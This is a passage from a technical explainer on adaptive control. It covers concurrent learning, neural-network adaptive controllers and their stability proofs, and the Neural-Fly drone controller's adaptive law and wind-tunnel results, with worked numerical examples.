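The conflict between regulation and excitation is still a research problem. Galatolo and Lippi (2026), in *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator*, note that successful regulation can remove the excitation needed to tell controller parameters apart. They give conditions under which the controller's parameters and the statistics of the plant's state converge together at small learning rates. The average update vanishes at the point they converge to, which is a weaker requirement than finding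 the plant's true parameters.

### Bursting

Missing excitation can also cause bursting. In Anderson's account, the estimates drift in directions the data cannot determine until they make the loop unstable. The resulting oscillation supplies the missing excitation, so the estimates move back to values that stabilize the loop. The oscillation then dies out, and the drift can begin again.

The two-parameter example reproduces the burst itself. With x held at 1 and an estimate on the line θ̂₁ + θ̂₂ = 2.5, small tracking errors obey

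d²e/dt² + (θ̂₁ − 1) de/dt + 20e = 0.

The errors decay to zero if θ̂₁ is above 1 and grow if it is below 1. The controller can track perfectly anywhere on the line, including the unstable part.

Suppose the estimate has reached (0.5, 2) and x is within a millionth of 1. For about 46 seconds the error is too small to matter. Then an oscillation with a period of 1.4 seconds appears, and x swings between about 0.78 and 1.22. Subtracting one adaptive law from the other shows what ends it. Since x − 1 = −e,

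d(θ̂₁ − θ̂₂)/dt = −10(x − 1)e = 10e².

The oscillation therefore raises θ̂₁ and lowers θ̂₂, and the loop settles at (1.5, 1), which is stable but not the true value. A weak leak towards (0.5, 2) would then cause another burst, as it did under sigma-modification. The stability proof bounds the error at 0.67 here, so it allows a burst of this size.

### Concurrent learning

At any instant, the standard law can only move the estimate along the current φ. If the plant was at x = −1 last week and is at x = 1 today, the update no longer uses last week's measurements. Girish Chowdhary and Eric Johnson proposed concurrent learning, which stores a few past measurements and uses them in the adaptive law together with the current ones. They showed in *Concurrent learning for convergence in adaptive control without persistency of excitation* (2010) that it can replace persistent excitation.

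For each stored moment j, the controller records the regressor φ_j and the push y_j that the plant received. In the example, y_j = dx/dt + x − u, which equals θᵀφ_j. The new law is

dθ̂/dt = −Γφe − Γ Σ φ_j(φ_jᵀθ̂ − y_j).

Each term in the sum compares the push that the current estimate predicts for a stored moment with the push that the controller recorded. With the usual V, the rate of change becomes

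dV/dt = −e² − θ̃ᵀΩθ̃, where Ω = Σ φ_jφ_jᵀ.

The original proof lacked the second term. If Ω has no zero eigenvalue, V falls whenever either error is non-zero, and both errors go to zero exponentially.

Suppose the record holds one point at x = 1 and one at x = −1. The two matrices φφᵀ add up to twice the identity, which has eigenvalue 2 in every direction. If the estimate starts again from (1.25, 1.25) with x at 1, the prediction at the recorded point x = −1 is wrong by 1.5, and correcting it moves the estimate straight towards (2, 0.5). The error falls by 99 per cent in about 0.23 seconds, while x stays at 1 because the two estimates always sum to 2.5. The estimate can no longer drift in any direction, so this cause of bursting disappears as well.

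Convergence is fast because two points determine a line, and you could solve the two equations by hand. Putting them into the adaptive law instead lets the controller keep its stability proof while the record is still incomplete.

The theorem requires the record to contain as many linearly independent regressors as there are parameters. Chowdhary and Johnson stress that a controller can check this rank condition as it runs. It cannot check persistent excitation, because that condition also depends on future regressors.

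### Choosing what to store

A record can satisfy the rank condition and still be poor. The table compares records for the example. The last column shows how far an error of 0.05 in one recorded push would move the fitted slope θ̂₁ from its true value.

| Stored values of x | Smallest eigenvalue of Ω | Error in θ̂₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0 | Undetermined |
| 1 and 0.9 | 0.0026 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
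| 1 and −1 | 2 | 0.025 |

The smallest eigenvalue also determines how fast the estimate converges, which is hundreds of times slower with points at 1 and 0.9 than with points at 1 and −1. Chowdhary and Johnson therefore propose an algorithm that tries replacing each stored point in turn with the newest one and keeps the replacement that most increases the smallest singular value. If no replacement increases it, the stored points stay as they are.

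They tested it in a 40-second simulation of wing rock, a rolling oscillation that agile aircraft can develop when their wings stall unevenly. The model has six parameters. Without stored data, the estimates stopped at wrong values once the aircraft was level. Filling the record once and never updating it gave a smallest singular value of 0.0265 at the end of the run, and the estimates were still converging to the true values. Replacing the oldest point each time gave 0.0980. The new algorithm gave 0.3519, and the estimates reached their true values within 20 seconds.

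Measuring y_j is harder than the formula suggests, because it contains dx/dt, which few sensors measure directly. Chowdhary and Johnson estimate it with a smoother that uses data from before and after the stored moment. Parikh, Kamalapurkar and Dixon, in *Integral Concurrent Learning*, avoid it by integrating the plant's equation over a short window of length Δ. In the example this gives

x(t) − x(t − Δ) = ∫(u − x)dτ + θ₁∫x dτ + θ₂Δ,

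and the controller can compute everything here except θ₁ and θ₂.

The proof has two phases. Until some time T, the recorded data are not rich enough, and the errors only stay bounded. After T, they decay exponentially. This requires only finite excitation, meaning that the integral condition holds over a single window rather than every window. An engineer can add a test signal at the start, stop once the smallest eigenvalue is large enough, and then let the plant follow its intended command.

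Later work has reduced what the designer must know. *Memory-Based Data-Driven MRAC Architecture Ensuring Parameter Convergence* (2016) handles linear plants without requiring knowledge of the state derivative or the input matrix, both of which concurrent learning had assumed were known. *Data-Driven Robust Model Reference Adaptive Control with Parameter Convergence* (2026) proves convergence under a rank condition that implies finite excitation but not persistent excitation. It also finds that noise in the data can help satisfy another condition of its theorem, because noise also makes the signals vary.

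### Flight tests on small quadrotors

In *Rapid Transfer Of Controllers Between UAVs Using Learning-Based Adaptive Control*, Chowdhary, Wu and colleagues tested the method at MIT on two quadrotors. They took the position-control gains from the well-tuned controller of a 316-gram quadrotor and used them unchanged on a 96-gram one, whose motors also responded differently to commands. The adaptive part of the controller had to make up the difference, using a weighted sum of 50 fixed functions and a record of 51 points.

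The small quadrotor first flew five sets of three figures of eight. With the borrowed gains alone, it strayed more than 30 centimetres from the path at its extremes. An ordinary adaptive controller did better but still missed the extremes, and raising its gain often caused oscillation. With concurrent learning, the horizontal error fell from one set to the next.

The team then flew eight irregular paths, the last four repeating the first four. The borrowed controller, a PI controller with an added derivative term, took over 100 seconds to follow the path well in one horizontal direction. After the team tuned its integral term by hand, it took about 20 seconds. The ordinary adaptive controller performed about as well as the hand-tuned one and did not improve with time. Concurrent learning had the lowest error of the four controllers, and its correction came to match the measured modelling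 error, which is better evidence of learning than the tracking error alone.

In this comparison, the team tuned only one term of the fixed controller, so fully retuning it might have closed some of the gap. The deterministic proof allows constant learning rates, but noise can make them cause oscillation, so the team reduced the rates after each set of figures of eight. Earlier tests on a helicopter with an extensively tuned controller showed a smaller benefit. In *Flight Test Validation of a Neural Network*, Chowdhary and Johnson describe the improvement over repeated manoeuvres in those tests as "modest but noticeable".

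### When the plant changes after the data were stored

Stored data describe the plant as it was when they were recorded. Suppose the example has recorded its two good points, at x = 1 and x = −1, before damage raises θ₁ from 2 to 5. The stored-data term in the adaptive law is then −20(θ̂ − θ_old), where θ_old = (2, 0.5). This is exactly a strong leak towards a prior estimate, with σ = 2. The current data pull the estimate towards the new value while the stored data pull it back, and the loop settles at x ≈ 2.6 instead of the commanded x = 1, with an estimate of about (4.1, 1.3). Without the stored data, the standard law would have brought x back to 1.

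A smaller fault has the same cause. If a gust adds 0.2 to the push just as the controller stores the point at x = −1, the record implies parameters of (1.9, 0.6), and the estimate stays there until the controller replaces the point.

The obvious remedy is to discard the old data, and Chowdhary and Johnson say that the record should start empty when a change has made earlier information inapplicable. The controller first has to notice the change. This is easy in the example, because at x = 2.6 the push predicted from the old record is 5.7 and the actual push is 13.5. The disturbance also supplies new data, since x passed through a range of values between 1 and 2.6. *Concurrent learning adaptive control for linear switched systems* (De La Torre, Chowdhary and Johnson, 2013) proves that after a switch in a linear plant, the record eventually meets the rank condition again without extra excitation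 from the command.

Kamalapurkar, Reish and colleagues (2017), in *Concurrent Learning for Parameter Estimation Using Dynamic State-Derivative Estimators*, delete data for a different reason. Their controller estimates dx/dt as it runs, and its early estimates may be wrong, so a purging algorithm discards the points recorded early on. They prove that the errors are uniformly ultimately bounded under finite excitation, but they need persistent excitation to prove that the errors go to zero.

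Gradual change is harder to handle, because no single moment separates good data from bad. The integral method moves θ outside an integral, which is valid only if θ is constant over the window, and Gaudio and colleagues argue that methods of this kind become intractable when the parameters vary. Their method keeps a running average of φφᵀ in which old data fade, rather than storing individual points, and uses this average to adjust a matrix of learning rates. Projection keeps those rates bounded. For parameters that vary at a limited speed, they prove that all errors stay bounded, and that during periods of sufficient excitation the errors shrink exponentially towards a region of fixed size.

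The designer therefore has to choose how long to keep using old data. A controller that keeps using it indefinitely needs excitation only once, but relies on the plant staying the same. Discarding old data lets the controller follow a changing plant, but it then needs new excitation for as long as the plant keeps changing.

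## Neural network controllers: guarantees that hold only on a region

The quadrotor tests of concurrent learning used a weighted sum of 50 fixed functions because nobody had an equation for the error being corrected. The standard proofs assume that the engineer knows the functions φ(x) and lacks only the constants θ. With friction in a gearbox or airflow around a damaged wing, the engineer may not know φ either. A neural network can take the place of φ, but the fit is approximate, and close only over a limited range of states.

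### Replacing the known functions

Let the plant be dx/dt = −x + u + f(x), where f is unknown. The designer picks a list of basis functions φ(x) and writes

f(x) = θᵀφ(x) + ε(x), with |ε(x)| ≤ ε_max for all x in a compact set.

Compact means closed and bounded, for example all x from −2 to 2. The constants θ are now the network's ideal weights, which make it fit f well on that set. They need not correspond to anything physical in the plant, and several choices of weights may fit equally well.

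For example, suppose f(x) = x² and the network uses five "tent" functions centred on −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Each tent equals 1 at its own centre and falls in a straight line to 0 at the neighbouring centres. With weights 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, the network's output joins points on the curve with straight lines. Between −2 and 2 the error is at most 0.25, and nine tents reduce this to about 0.06. At x = 3, however, every tent is zero, so the output is 0 while f is 9.

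The advantage is that one set of basis functions can serve every sufficiently smooth f, whereas a classical adaptive controller needs a new φ for each type of robot arm (Lewis, Jagannathan and Yeşildirek, *Neural Network Control of Robot Manipulators and Nonlinear Systems*, 1999).

### The apparent circle in the proof

If the controller applies u = r − θ̂ᵀφ(x), the tracking error obeys

de/dt = −e + θ̃ᵀφ(x) − ε(x).

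This is the familiar error equation with ε in place of a disturbance, so leakage, projection and dead zones still apply. But the earlier proofs assumed a disturbance bound that held everywhere, whereas the bound on ε holds only while x stays in the set. The proof that x stays in the set uses the bound on ε, so the argument looks circular.

Restricting the starting conditions removes the circular reasoning. Suppose the command and x_m are zero, so that |x| = |e|, and the network is accurate while |e| is at most 2. For x to leave this region, |e| would first have to reach 2. Until then the bound on ε would hold, so V would stay at or below the larger of its initial value and its ultimate bound. If both are below 2, then e²/2, which is at most V, also stays below 2, so |e| cannot reach 2.

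Take sigma-modification with σ = 0.1 and Γ = 10, so that Γσ = 1. The calculation that gave ultimate boundedness for a disturbance now gives

dV/dt ≤ −V + (ε_max² + σ‖θ‖²)/2.

Suppose ε_max = 0.1 and the ideal weights have Euclidean norm 2. Then V ends up at or below 0.205, so |e| is eventually at most 0.64. If the weights start at zero, the parameter error contributes 0.2 to V, so the argument works for any initial tracking error below about 1.9.

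If the ideal weights have norm 10, the ultimate bound on |e| is 3.2, which lies outside the region where the calculation is valid. V also starts at 5 or more even if the initial tracking error is zero, so the argument fails.

The loop might still behave well, since the bound covers the worst case, but the state can leave the region. If f equals 10 everywhere inside the region and the network has the single basis function φ = 1, then x rises from 0 to about 2.7 in half a second. Setting σ = 0.01 and Γ = 100 would reduce the ultimate bound to about 1 and make the proof hold, although a higher adaptation gain makes the loop less tolerant of delay.

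A more accurate network can make the guarantee worse. With σ = 0.1 and Γ = 10, the network with five tents has weights of norm 5.8 and an ultimate bound of 1.86, just inside the region. The network with nine tents fits x² better, but its weights have norm 6.7, and the bound rises to 2.10.

Most of this bound comes from adapting the weights. With the weights fixed at their ideal values, only ε would remain, and |e| would eventually be at most 0.1. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) likewise treats a network's learning error as an outside disturbance and obtains a steady-state bound proportional to it.

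### Sanner and Slotine: a second controller outside the region

*Gaussian networks for direct adaptive control* (Sanner and Slotine, 1992) uses Gaussian functions as the basis and proves global stability for a class of nonlinear plants. Their patent, *Stable adaptive neural network controller* (Sanner and Slotine, 1993), explains how the controller's parts fit together.

The design assumes a limit on how rapidly f can vary from one state to another. Sampling theory, which engineers use to decide how often to sample an audio signal, then determines how closely to space the Gaussians on a regular grid. The approximation error has three sources: variation in f that is too rapid for the grid, the Gaussians' imperfect shape, and their finite number. The design keeps the error from each source below a third of the total allowed.

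An assumption of this kind is necessary, because measurements at a finite number of states cannot by themselves limit the error between those states. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists regularity assumptions, such as a limit on how steeply a function can change, as the source of deterministic error bounds for neural network models.

Inside the normal operating range, Sanner and Slotine treat the remaining error as a bounded disturbance and adapt the weights with a dead zone. Outside it, the Gaussians fade to zero, as the tents do, and the network's output can have the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. Adaptation can't correct this, because the adaptive law multiplies the error by φ(x), which is also near zero there. In the tent example with a zero command, the network contributes nothing once the plant reaches x = 3, and the plant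 obeys dx/dt = −x + x². In the model, x becomes infinite about 0.4 seconds later.

A sliding controller therefore takes over outside the range. It pushes the state back hard enough to overcome the largest f that the designer considers possible, without learning f. If the designer of the tent example knows that |f(x)| never exceeds 2x², a push of that size towards zero is always enough. The weights stop changing while only the sliding controller is acting, so the parameter error's share of V cannot grow there. The controller blends its two modes smoothly between the two regions, because an abrupt switch could make it chatter back and forth at the boundary.

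So the guarantee outside the region comes from a fixed sliding controller and a known limit on f, much like the "safety net" that Rohrs and colleagues later accepted. The network improves accuracy. Sanner and Slotine turn the sliding controller off inside the region because it relies on crude limits and may require large control inputs.

### Lewis: limits on the starting error

Frank Lewis and colleagues kept a single controller and restricted where it could start. *Multilayer neural-net robot controller with guaranteed tracking performance* (Lewis, Yesildirek and Liu, 1996) presents such a controller for rigid robot arms, using a neural network that needs no training beforehand. The 1999 book proves the simpler one-layer case first.

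The arm's motors receive the network's output plus K times a weighted sum of the position and velocity errors. V uses this combined error in place of e, weighted by the arm's inertia matrix. The inertia changes as the arm moves, but for a rigid arm the resulting term in dV/dt cancels against another term from the equations of motion. The network's weights start at zero, so at first the arm runs only on the error feedback, which is ordinary proportional-derivative control, and the designer doesn't need to find stabilizing weights in advance.

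Lewis and colleagues prove three results. With a perfect approximation and no disturbance, ordinary gradient updates drive the error to zero. With approximation error or a disturbance, the same updates keep the error and the weights bounded if φ is persistently exciting. Without that excitation, the weights can drift, which the neural network literature called "overtraining", and e-modification is the remedy.

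In single-state form, with feedback gain K, leak strength κ and a known bound B on the norm of the ideal weights, the third result comes from

dV/dt ≤ −|e| [K|e| + κ‖θ̃‖(‖θ̃‖ − B) − ε_max − d_max].

The middle term in the bracket is never below −κB²/4, so V falls whenever |e| exceeds (κB²/4 + ε_max + d_max)/K. The designer chooses K to keep this threshold inside the allowed region. If the threshold must stay below 2, with κ = 0.1, ε_max = 0.1 and no disturbance, K must exceed 0.1 when B is 2 and 1.3 when B is 10.

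The theorem also requires the tracking error to start within the allowed region. Lewis and colleagues call it a key feature that this condition does not involve the initial weights. That seems too generous, because V also includes the weight error, so the tracking error can grow as the weight error shrinks, even while V falls. With the same constant push of 10 and K = 1.5, κ = 0.1 and Γ = 10, the gain meets the condition, but the tracking error starts at zero and reaches about 2.5. A complete argument must also limit the starting value of V, as in the sigma-modification example.

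Lewis and colleagues advise designers to simulate the controller with more and more basis functions until performance stops improving, rather than compute the constants in these conditions. This is sensible engineering, but it doesn't check whether the proof's conditions hold.

### The cost of covering the region

A grid with ten basis functions per axis needs 10 functions for one state, 100 for two and 10ⁿ for n. A robot arm with six joints has twelve states (six positions and six velocities), so its grid would need a trillion functions. Sanner and Slotine note that the grid can be coarser in directions where f changes slowly, but the number of functions still grows exponentially with the number of states.

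The growth in the number of functions also raises the ultimate bound in the stability proof. Suppose each ideal weight is only 0.2. The norm of the weights is then 2 for a hundred functions in two dimensions, 6.3 for a thousand in three, and 20 for ten thousand in four. With σ = 0.1, Γ = 10 and ε_max = 0.1, the corresponding ultimate bounds are 0.64, slightly above 2, and 6.3. If the allowed region is 2, the proof works in two dimensions but fails in three.

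### Adapting every layer

Deep networks avoid the grid because their hidden layers learn basis functions suited to the task. However, the hidden weights enter the output nonlinearly, so the unknown part of the plant no longer has the form θᵀφ(x).

According to *Simultaneous Online System Identification and Control* (2023), early work adapted both layers of networks with one hidden layer. Later controllers for deep networks adapted the outer layer continuously but updated the inner layers either in occasional batches or online by rules not derived from a stability analysis. Neural-Fly instead freezes the inner layers. In 2022, Omkar Patil, Duc Le, Max Greene and Warren Dixon published update laws for every layer of a fully connected network, all derived from one Lyapunov analysis.

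Write the network's output as Φ(x, θ̂), and let Φ′ be its derivative with respect to the weights, which backpropagation computes. A Taylor expansion gives

Φ(x, θ̂) − Φ(x, θ) = Φ′θ̃ − R,

where the residual R is at most a constant times ‖θ̃‖² on a bounded set of states and weights. The first term has the form that the original proof needs, with Φ′ in place of φᵀ. The law dθ̂/dt = −ΓΦ′ᵀe therefore cancels it. Apart from −e², what remains in dV/dt is −e(R + ε), which the designer has to treat like the effect of a disturbance.

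The smallest two-layer example is Φ = wvx, with one weight in each layer. Its residual is exactly w̃ṽx, the product of the two weight errors and x. At x = 2, errors of 0.1 in both weights leave a residual of 0.02, but errors of 2 leave a residual of 8. The cancellation therefore works well only near the ideal weights. Starting both weights at zero, as Lewis and colleagues do with one layer, would also fail, because Φ′ would be zero and neither weight would ever move.

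Projection helps here because its limit on ‖θ̃‖ also limits the residual R while x stays in the region. The designer can then accept an ultimate bound or add feedback strong enough to dominate the residual. *Lyapunov-Based Deep Residual Neural Network (ResNet) Adaptive Control* (Patil, Le and colleagues, 2024) extended the laws to residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, and proved that the tracking error goes to zero. In simulation, tracking and function approximation were 64 per cent better than with a fully connected network.

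These proofs do not show that the network has learned the plant. *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (2025) adds stored data to help the network do so, as in concurrent learning, together with projection and leakage. Each stored point then adds its own Taylor residual to the update law. *LyLA-Therm* (2025) instead adds randomness to the weight updates to encourage exploration, and proves ultimate boundedness in a probabilistic sense. *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2025) extends this line of work to the transformer, the architecture behind large language models.

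### Neural ODEs with stored trajectories

Concurrent learning needs an estimate of dx/dt, which is sensitive to noise. Patil (2026), in *Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning*, avoids that estimate by using a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), a network that outputs the plant's rate of change. The method simulates the network's model for a short time from a stored state and compares the result with the recorded trajectory.

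The analysis is difficult because each weight affects the prediction through the whole simulation. Patil proves that the gradient still splits into a positive semi-definite matrix times the parameter error, plus a perturbation with a computable bound. That bound grows with the length of the stretch, so the proof works better for short stretches. The law again combines projection, which keeps the weights where the bounds apply, with leakage strong enough to dominate the perturbation.

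Patil tested the method on four simulated machines, using networks with one hidden layer and 73 to 162 parameters. Each run lasted 60 seconds. The table gives the median error when predicting one second ahead, as a fraction of the state's normal variation.

| Task | Parameters | Before learning | Concurrent learning: clean data / noisy data | Stored trajectories: clean data / noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
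| Pendulum | 73 | 2.16 | 0.195 / 1.642 | 0.035 / 0.038 |
| Pole on a cart | 146 | 2.08 | 0.251 / 1.984 | 0.381 / 0.302 |
| Two-link acrobot | 162 | 1.52 | 1.409 / 2.015 | 1.545 / 1.279 |
| Reaching arm | 162 | 1.71 | 0.064 / 0.215 | 0.069 / 0.075 |

The new method was much less sensitive to noise on three of the tasks but learned almost nothing useful about the acrobot. Much of the robustness seems to come from comparing trajectories. Adam, a standard optimizer, reached 0.141 on the noisy pendulum and 0.088 on the noisy reaching arm using the same stored data. No method learned a six-link swimmer with a 356-parameter network.

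The guarantee is also narrower than a controller would need. It concerns identification, and it avoids the circular argument by assuming that the plant's state stays bounded. In the tests, a separate stabilizing input had to keep the state bounded. Without excitation, the certified limit on the parameter error is no smaller than about twice the radius of the allowed set, a limit that projection already guarantees by itself. Patil tuned the gains for performance, and the simulations remained stable with gains well below the thresholds that the proof requires.

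### Limiting the controller's gain

*Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) restricts how the network maps inputs to outputs but leaves its weights free. The controller contains a model of the plant and subtracts the model's prediction from each measured state. The network computes the control input from these differences. If the model is exact, each difference is the latest disturbance to the plant.

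The loop is stable if the plant and the network both have finite gains and the network does not change. The plant's gain, γ_F, limits the total size of the state relative to the combined size of the inputs and disturbances. The network's gain, γ_M, limits the total size of its output relative to that of its input. The network's architecture enforces a chosen γ_M for any weights, so training can stop early without endangering stability.

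Changing the weights during operation is riskier, because switching between two stabilizing controllers can itself destabilize a plant. At each update, the controller clears the network's memory and feeds it the current state as if it were a new disturbance. Saccani and colleagues allow the update only if

γ_F(γ_M + 1)|x| ≤ r,

where r is that update's share of a budget. If the size measure is total energy, the squares of all the shares must have a finite sum, so that even infinitely many updates add only a finite disturbance.

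For example, let γ_F = 2 and r = 4. At |x| = 0.5, the new network may have a gain of up to 3. At |x| = 2 the permitted gain is zero, so the controller keeps its old weights. If a later update has r = 1 and the engineer still wants a gain of 3, the controller must wait until |x| is at most 0.125.

In one simulated test, two point-mass robots with eight states between them passed through a narrow valley while the controller attempted an update every 0.1 seconds. Over 50 runs, the average combined penalty for tracking error, control effort and near-collisions was 35.1 per cent lower than with a fixed network trained in advance, and 40.3 per cent lower when sudden disturbances were added. In a second test, a robot followed a circular path around two moving obstacles, and the penalty was again lower than with the fixed network.

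This guarantee assumes that the plant already has finite gain, if necessary with the help of a baseline controller, and that the model is exact. It does not need a region on which the network approximates an unknown function. If the model were wrong, the controller's past inputs would affect its estimate of the disturbance, creating a feedback loop that the proof does not cover. Saccani and colleagues leave robustness to such errors for future work. The energy version also assumes that disturbances die away, so under a persistent disturbance the shrinking budget may stop the updates.

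## Neural-Fly: adapting only the last layer over frozen features

Adapting every layer of a network leaves a residual in the stability proof that does not cancel. An engineer can instead train the hidden layers in advance, freeze them, and let the controller adapt only the last layer. Adapters for language models similarly add a few trainable weights to a frozen network. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach on a drone at Caltech. The controller, Neural-Fly, keeps about 6,900 network weights fixed in flight and adapts twelve coefficients.

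### Separating the wind from the drone's motion

The wind's push on a drone depends both on the wind and on how the drone is moving. Neural-Fly treats each component of this push as

f(x, w) = φ(x)ᵀθ(w) + d,

where x describes the drone's motion, w is the wind, and d is whatever the first term misses. The network's outputs are the features φ, which are the same functions in every wind. Only the coefficients θ depend on the wind.

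A crude model of drag shows how such a split can work. Suppose a drone flies downwind at speed v in a wind of speed w, and the push is (w − v)² = w² − 2wv + v². The features 1, v and v² represent this push exactly, with coefficients w², −2w and 1. The controller doesn't need to measure the wind if it can find these coefficients. O'Connell and colleagues prove that any analytic function of the motion and the wind (roughly, a very smooth one) can be split this way to any desired accuracy, given enough features.

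Freezing the network turns φ into a list of known functions, so the unknown coefficients enter linearly and the standard proof applies again. In the earlier two-layer example, freezing the inner weight at any non-zero value removes the residual by making that weight part of the known feature. The representation error d remains, since no choice of coefficients can remove it.

### Training on twelve minutes of flight

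The team flew the drone along random paths for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from still air to 6.1 metres per second. Recording at 50 hertz gave 36,000 data points. For each point, they computed the acceleration numerically and subtracted the forces given by the drone's known equations, which left a noisy measurement y of the wind's force. The network takes eleven inputs (velocity, attitude and the four motor commands) and produces four features. Each of the three force components has its own four coefficients.

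At each training step, the algorithm picks one of the six winds and draws two batches of data from it. Least squares on the first batch gives the best coefficients for the current features. The algorithm then tests those coefficients on the second batch and changes the network to reduce the prediction error. The aim of this method, called meta-learning, is to find features with which a quick fit to new data predicts well.

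A network can predict well in training and still learn features that fail in other conditions. A drone pitches into the wind, so its pitch angle partly indicates the wind speed. The network could learn to treat a steep pitch as a sign of strong wind and predict the wind's force correctly in every training flight without changing the coefficients. If the drone then pitched steeply during a hard manoeuvre in still air, the network would predict the force of a strong wind.

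To discourage this, the team trained a second network, the discriminator, to identify the wind from the features. The feature network minimizes

prediction error − α × (the discriminator's error), with α = 0.1,

so it does better when the discriminator does worse. The two networks train in alternation. In validation on figure-of-eight flights, this adversarial term prevented the overfitting that otherwise appeared after about 300 passes through the data. O'Connell and colleagues recommend a small α because a large one can make the predictions worse, presumably since the push really does depend on pitch.

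Neural-Fly also uses spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can magnify a change in its input, and therefore limits the slope of the whole network. This is meant to improve predictions on unseen data and to keep the motor commands stable. The commands are an input to the network, but they also depend on its prediction, so Neural-Fly breaks the loop by using the commands from the previous time step. If a change in the commands alters the predicted push by only half as much, for example, the mismatch between successive commands halves at each step and shrinks toward zero. The slope of the prediction also depends on the coefficients, so they must not grow too large either.

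### The adaptive law

In flight, the controller subtracts the predicted push φᵀθ̂ from its command. Let e be the velocity error plus a fixed multiple of the position error. For one force component, the adaptive law is

dθ̂/dt = −λθ̂ − Pφ(φᵀθ̂ − y)/R − Pφe.

The first term is leakage, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. The second, the prediction-error term, compares the predicted push with the measured one and can correct the coefficients even when the drone is exactly on its path. A larger R gives noisy measurements less weight. The last, the tracking-error term, is the standard law with P in place of the constant gain Γ. Control engineers call a law that uses both errors composite adaptation.

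(O'Connell and colleagues define the error as actual minus wanted, so their tracking term has a plus sign. The discrete version in their supplement prints a minus sign, which would not cancel in the proof.)

The gain P also changes in flight:

dP/dt = −2λP + Q − PφφᵀP/R.

Without the tracking-error term, these two equations form a Kalman–Bucy filter, a standard method for estimating changing quantities from noisy data. P then measures the uncertainty in the coefficients. It grows at a rate set by Q, because the wind may be changing, and shrinks in the directions that affect the current measurements.

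For example, suppose a single feature equals 1 in some manoeuvres and 0 in others, with R = 1 and roughly the team's values of λ = 0.01 and Q = 0.1. P settles at about 0.31 while the feature is 1 and climbs towards Q/(2λ) = 5 while it is 0. When the feature returns to 1 after a long gap, its coefficient therefore adapts at first about sixteen times as fast as it does once P has settled.

### Why the error shrinks to a region

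The single-state plant from the previous section is enough to show the proof. With an unknown push f, the tracking error obeys

de/dt = −e + φᵀθ̃ − d.

Let the measured push be y = f + ε, where ε is noise, and take

V = e²/2 + θ̃ᵀP⁻¹θ̃/2.

The tracking-error term in the law cancels the product of e and φᵀθ̃, as in the standard proof. After some algebra,

dV/dt = −e² − (φᵀθ̃)²/(2R) − θ̃ᵀP⁻¹QP⁻¹θ̃/2 − ed + θ̃ᵀφ(d + ε)/R − θ̃ᵀP⁻¹(λθ + dθ/dt).

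The first three terms grow with the square of the errors and the others only in proportion to them, so V falls when the errors are large. If W = √(2V), this becomes

dW/dt ≤ −ρW + D,

where ρ is a positive rate and D collects the effects of d, ε, λθ and dθ/dt. W therefore shrinks exponentially until it is close to D/ρ or below it.

O'Connell and colleagues prove the same result for a general class of robots. The position error converges exponentially to a region whose radius is at most the largest value over time of

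C₁|d| + C₂|ε| + C₃(λ|θ| + |dθ/dt|),

where the constants depend on the features, the gains and the robot's inertia. The first two parts are the representation error and the measurement noise. The last covers the leak, which has an effect even in a steady wind, and the rate at which the wind changes.

In the example with one active feature, suppose θ is about 2, there is no measurement noise, and the features miss at most 0.1 of the push. Once P has settled, the proven limit on |e| is about 0.43 in a steady wind. If θ rises by 0.5 per second, the limit increases to 3.2, although the actual error would be only about 0.8.

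The proof doesn't require persistent excitation, but it guarantees little about coefficients whose features the flight doesn't excite. If the feature stays at 0, the law reduces to dθ̂/dt = −λθ̂, and the estimate leaks towards zero with a time constant of 100 seconds. The parameter error then converges only to a region as large as θ itself. The leak is still useful because it keeps P bounded while there are no data. If P grew without limit, the third term in dV/dt would shrink towards zero and the exponential guarantee would be lost.

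### Wind-tunnel results

The test drone weighed about 2.6 kilograms and was 85 centimetres wide. Its position controller ran 50 times a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap, credit-card-sized computer, alongside a standard commercial-type autopilot. The drone flew six laps of a figure of eight 2.5 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall in front of a wall of 1,296 fans.

The team compared Neural-Fly against conventional feedback with an integral term, an L1 adaptive controller, and incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI). The last two estimate the unexplained force directly from recent measurements. All the controllers used the same proportional and derivative gains. The team also tested two variants of Neural-Fly, one with features trained on a smaller drone and one with constant features. The table gives the mean position error in centimetres.

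| Controller | Still air | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | 8.5 + 2.4 sin t m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, with integral term | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| L1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Neural-Fly, constant features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, features from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

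O'Connell and colleagues report average improvements of 66 per cent over the conventional controller, 42 per cent over L1 and 35 per cent over INDI. The variant with constant features is a better test of the learning because it uses the same composite law. The learned features reduced the error by 22 to 43 per cent compared with this variant.

The recorded forces help explain the difference. The force estimates from INDI, L1 and the constant-feature variant all lagged slightly behind the measured force, and raising the gains to reduce the lag amplified the noise. With learned features, the predicted force changes as soon as the drone turns, even if the coefficients stay the same.

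The last three columns lie partly or wholly outside the training data, which contained only steady winds of up to 6.1 metres per second. Caltech's *Rapid Adaptation of Deep Learning Teaches Drones to Survive Any Weather* points out that the fastest test wind was twice the fastest training wind, and takes this as a sign that Neural-Fly could cope with harsher weather. The results support some extrapolation in wind speed, but Neural-Fly's lead over INDI narrowed to 14 per cent in the fastest wind, where the predicted and measured forces visibly disagreed. The tests used nearly uniform wind from fans, so they fall well short of supporting the title's claim about "any weather".

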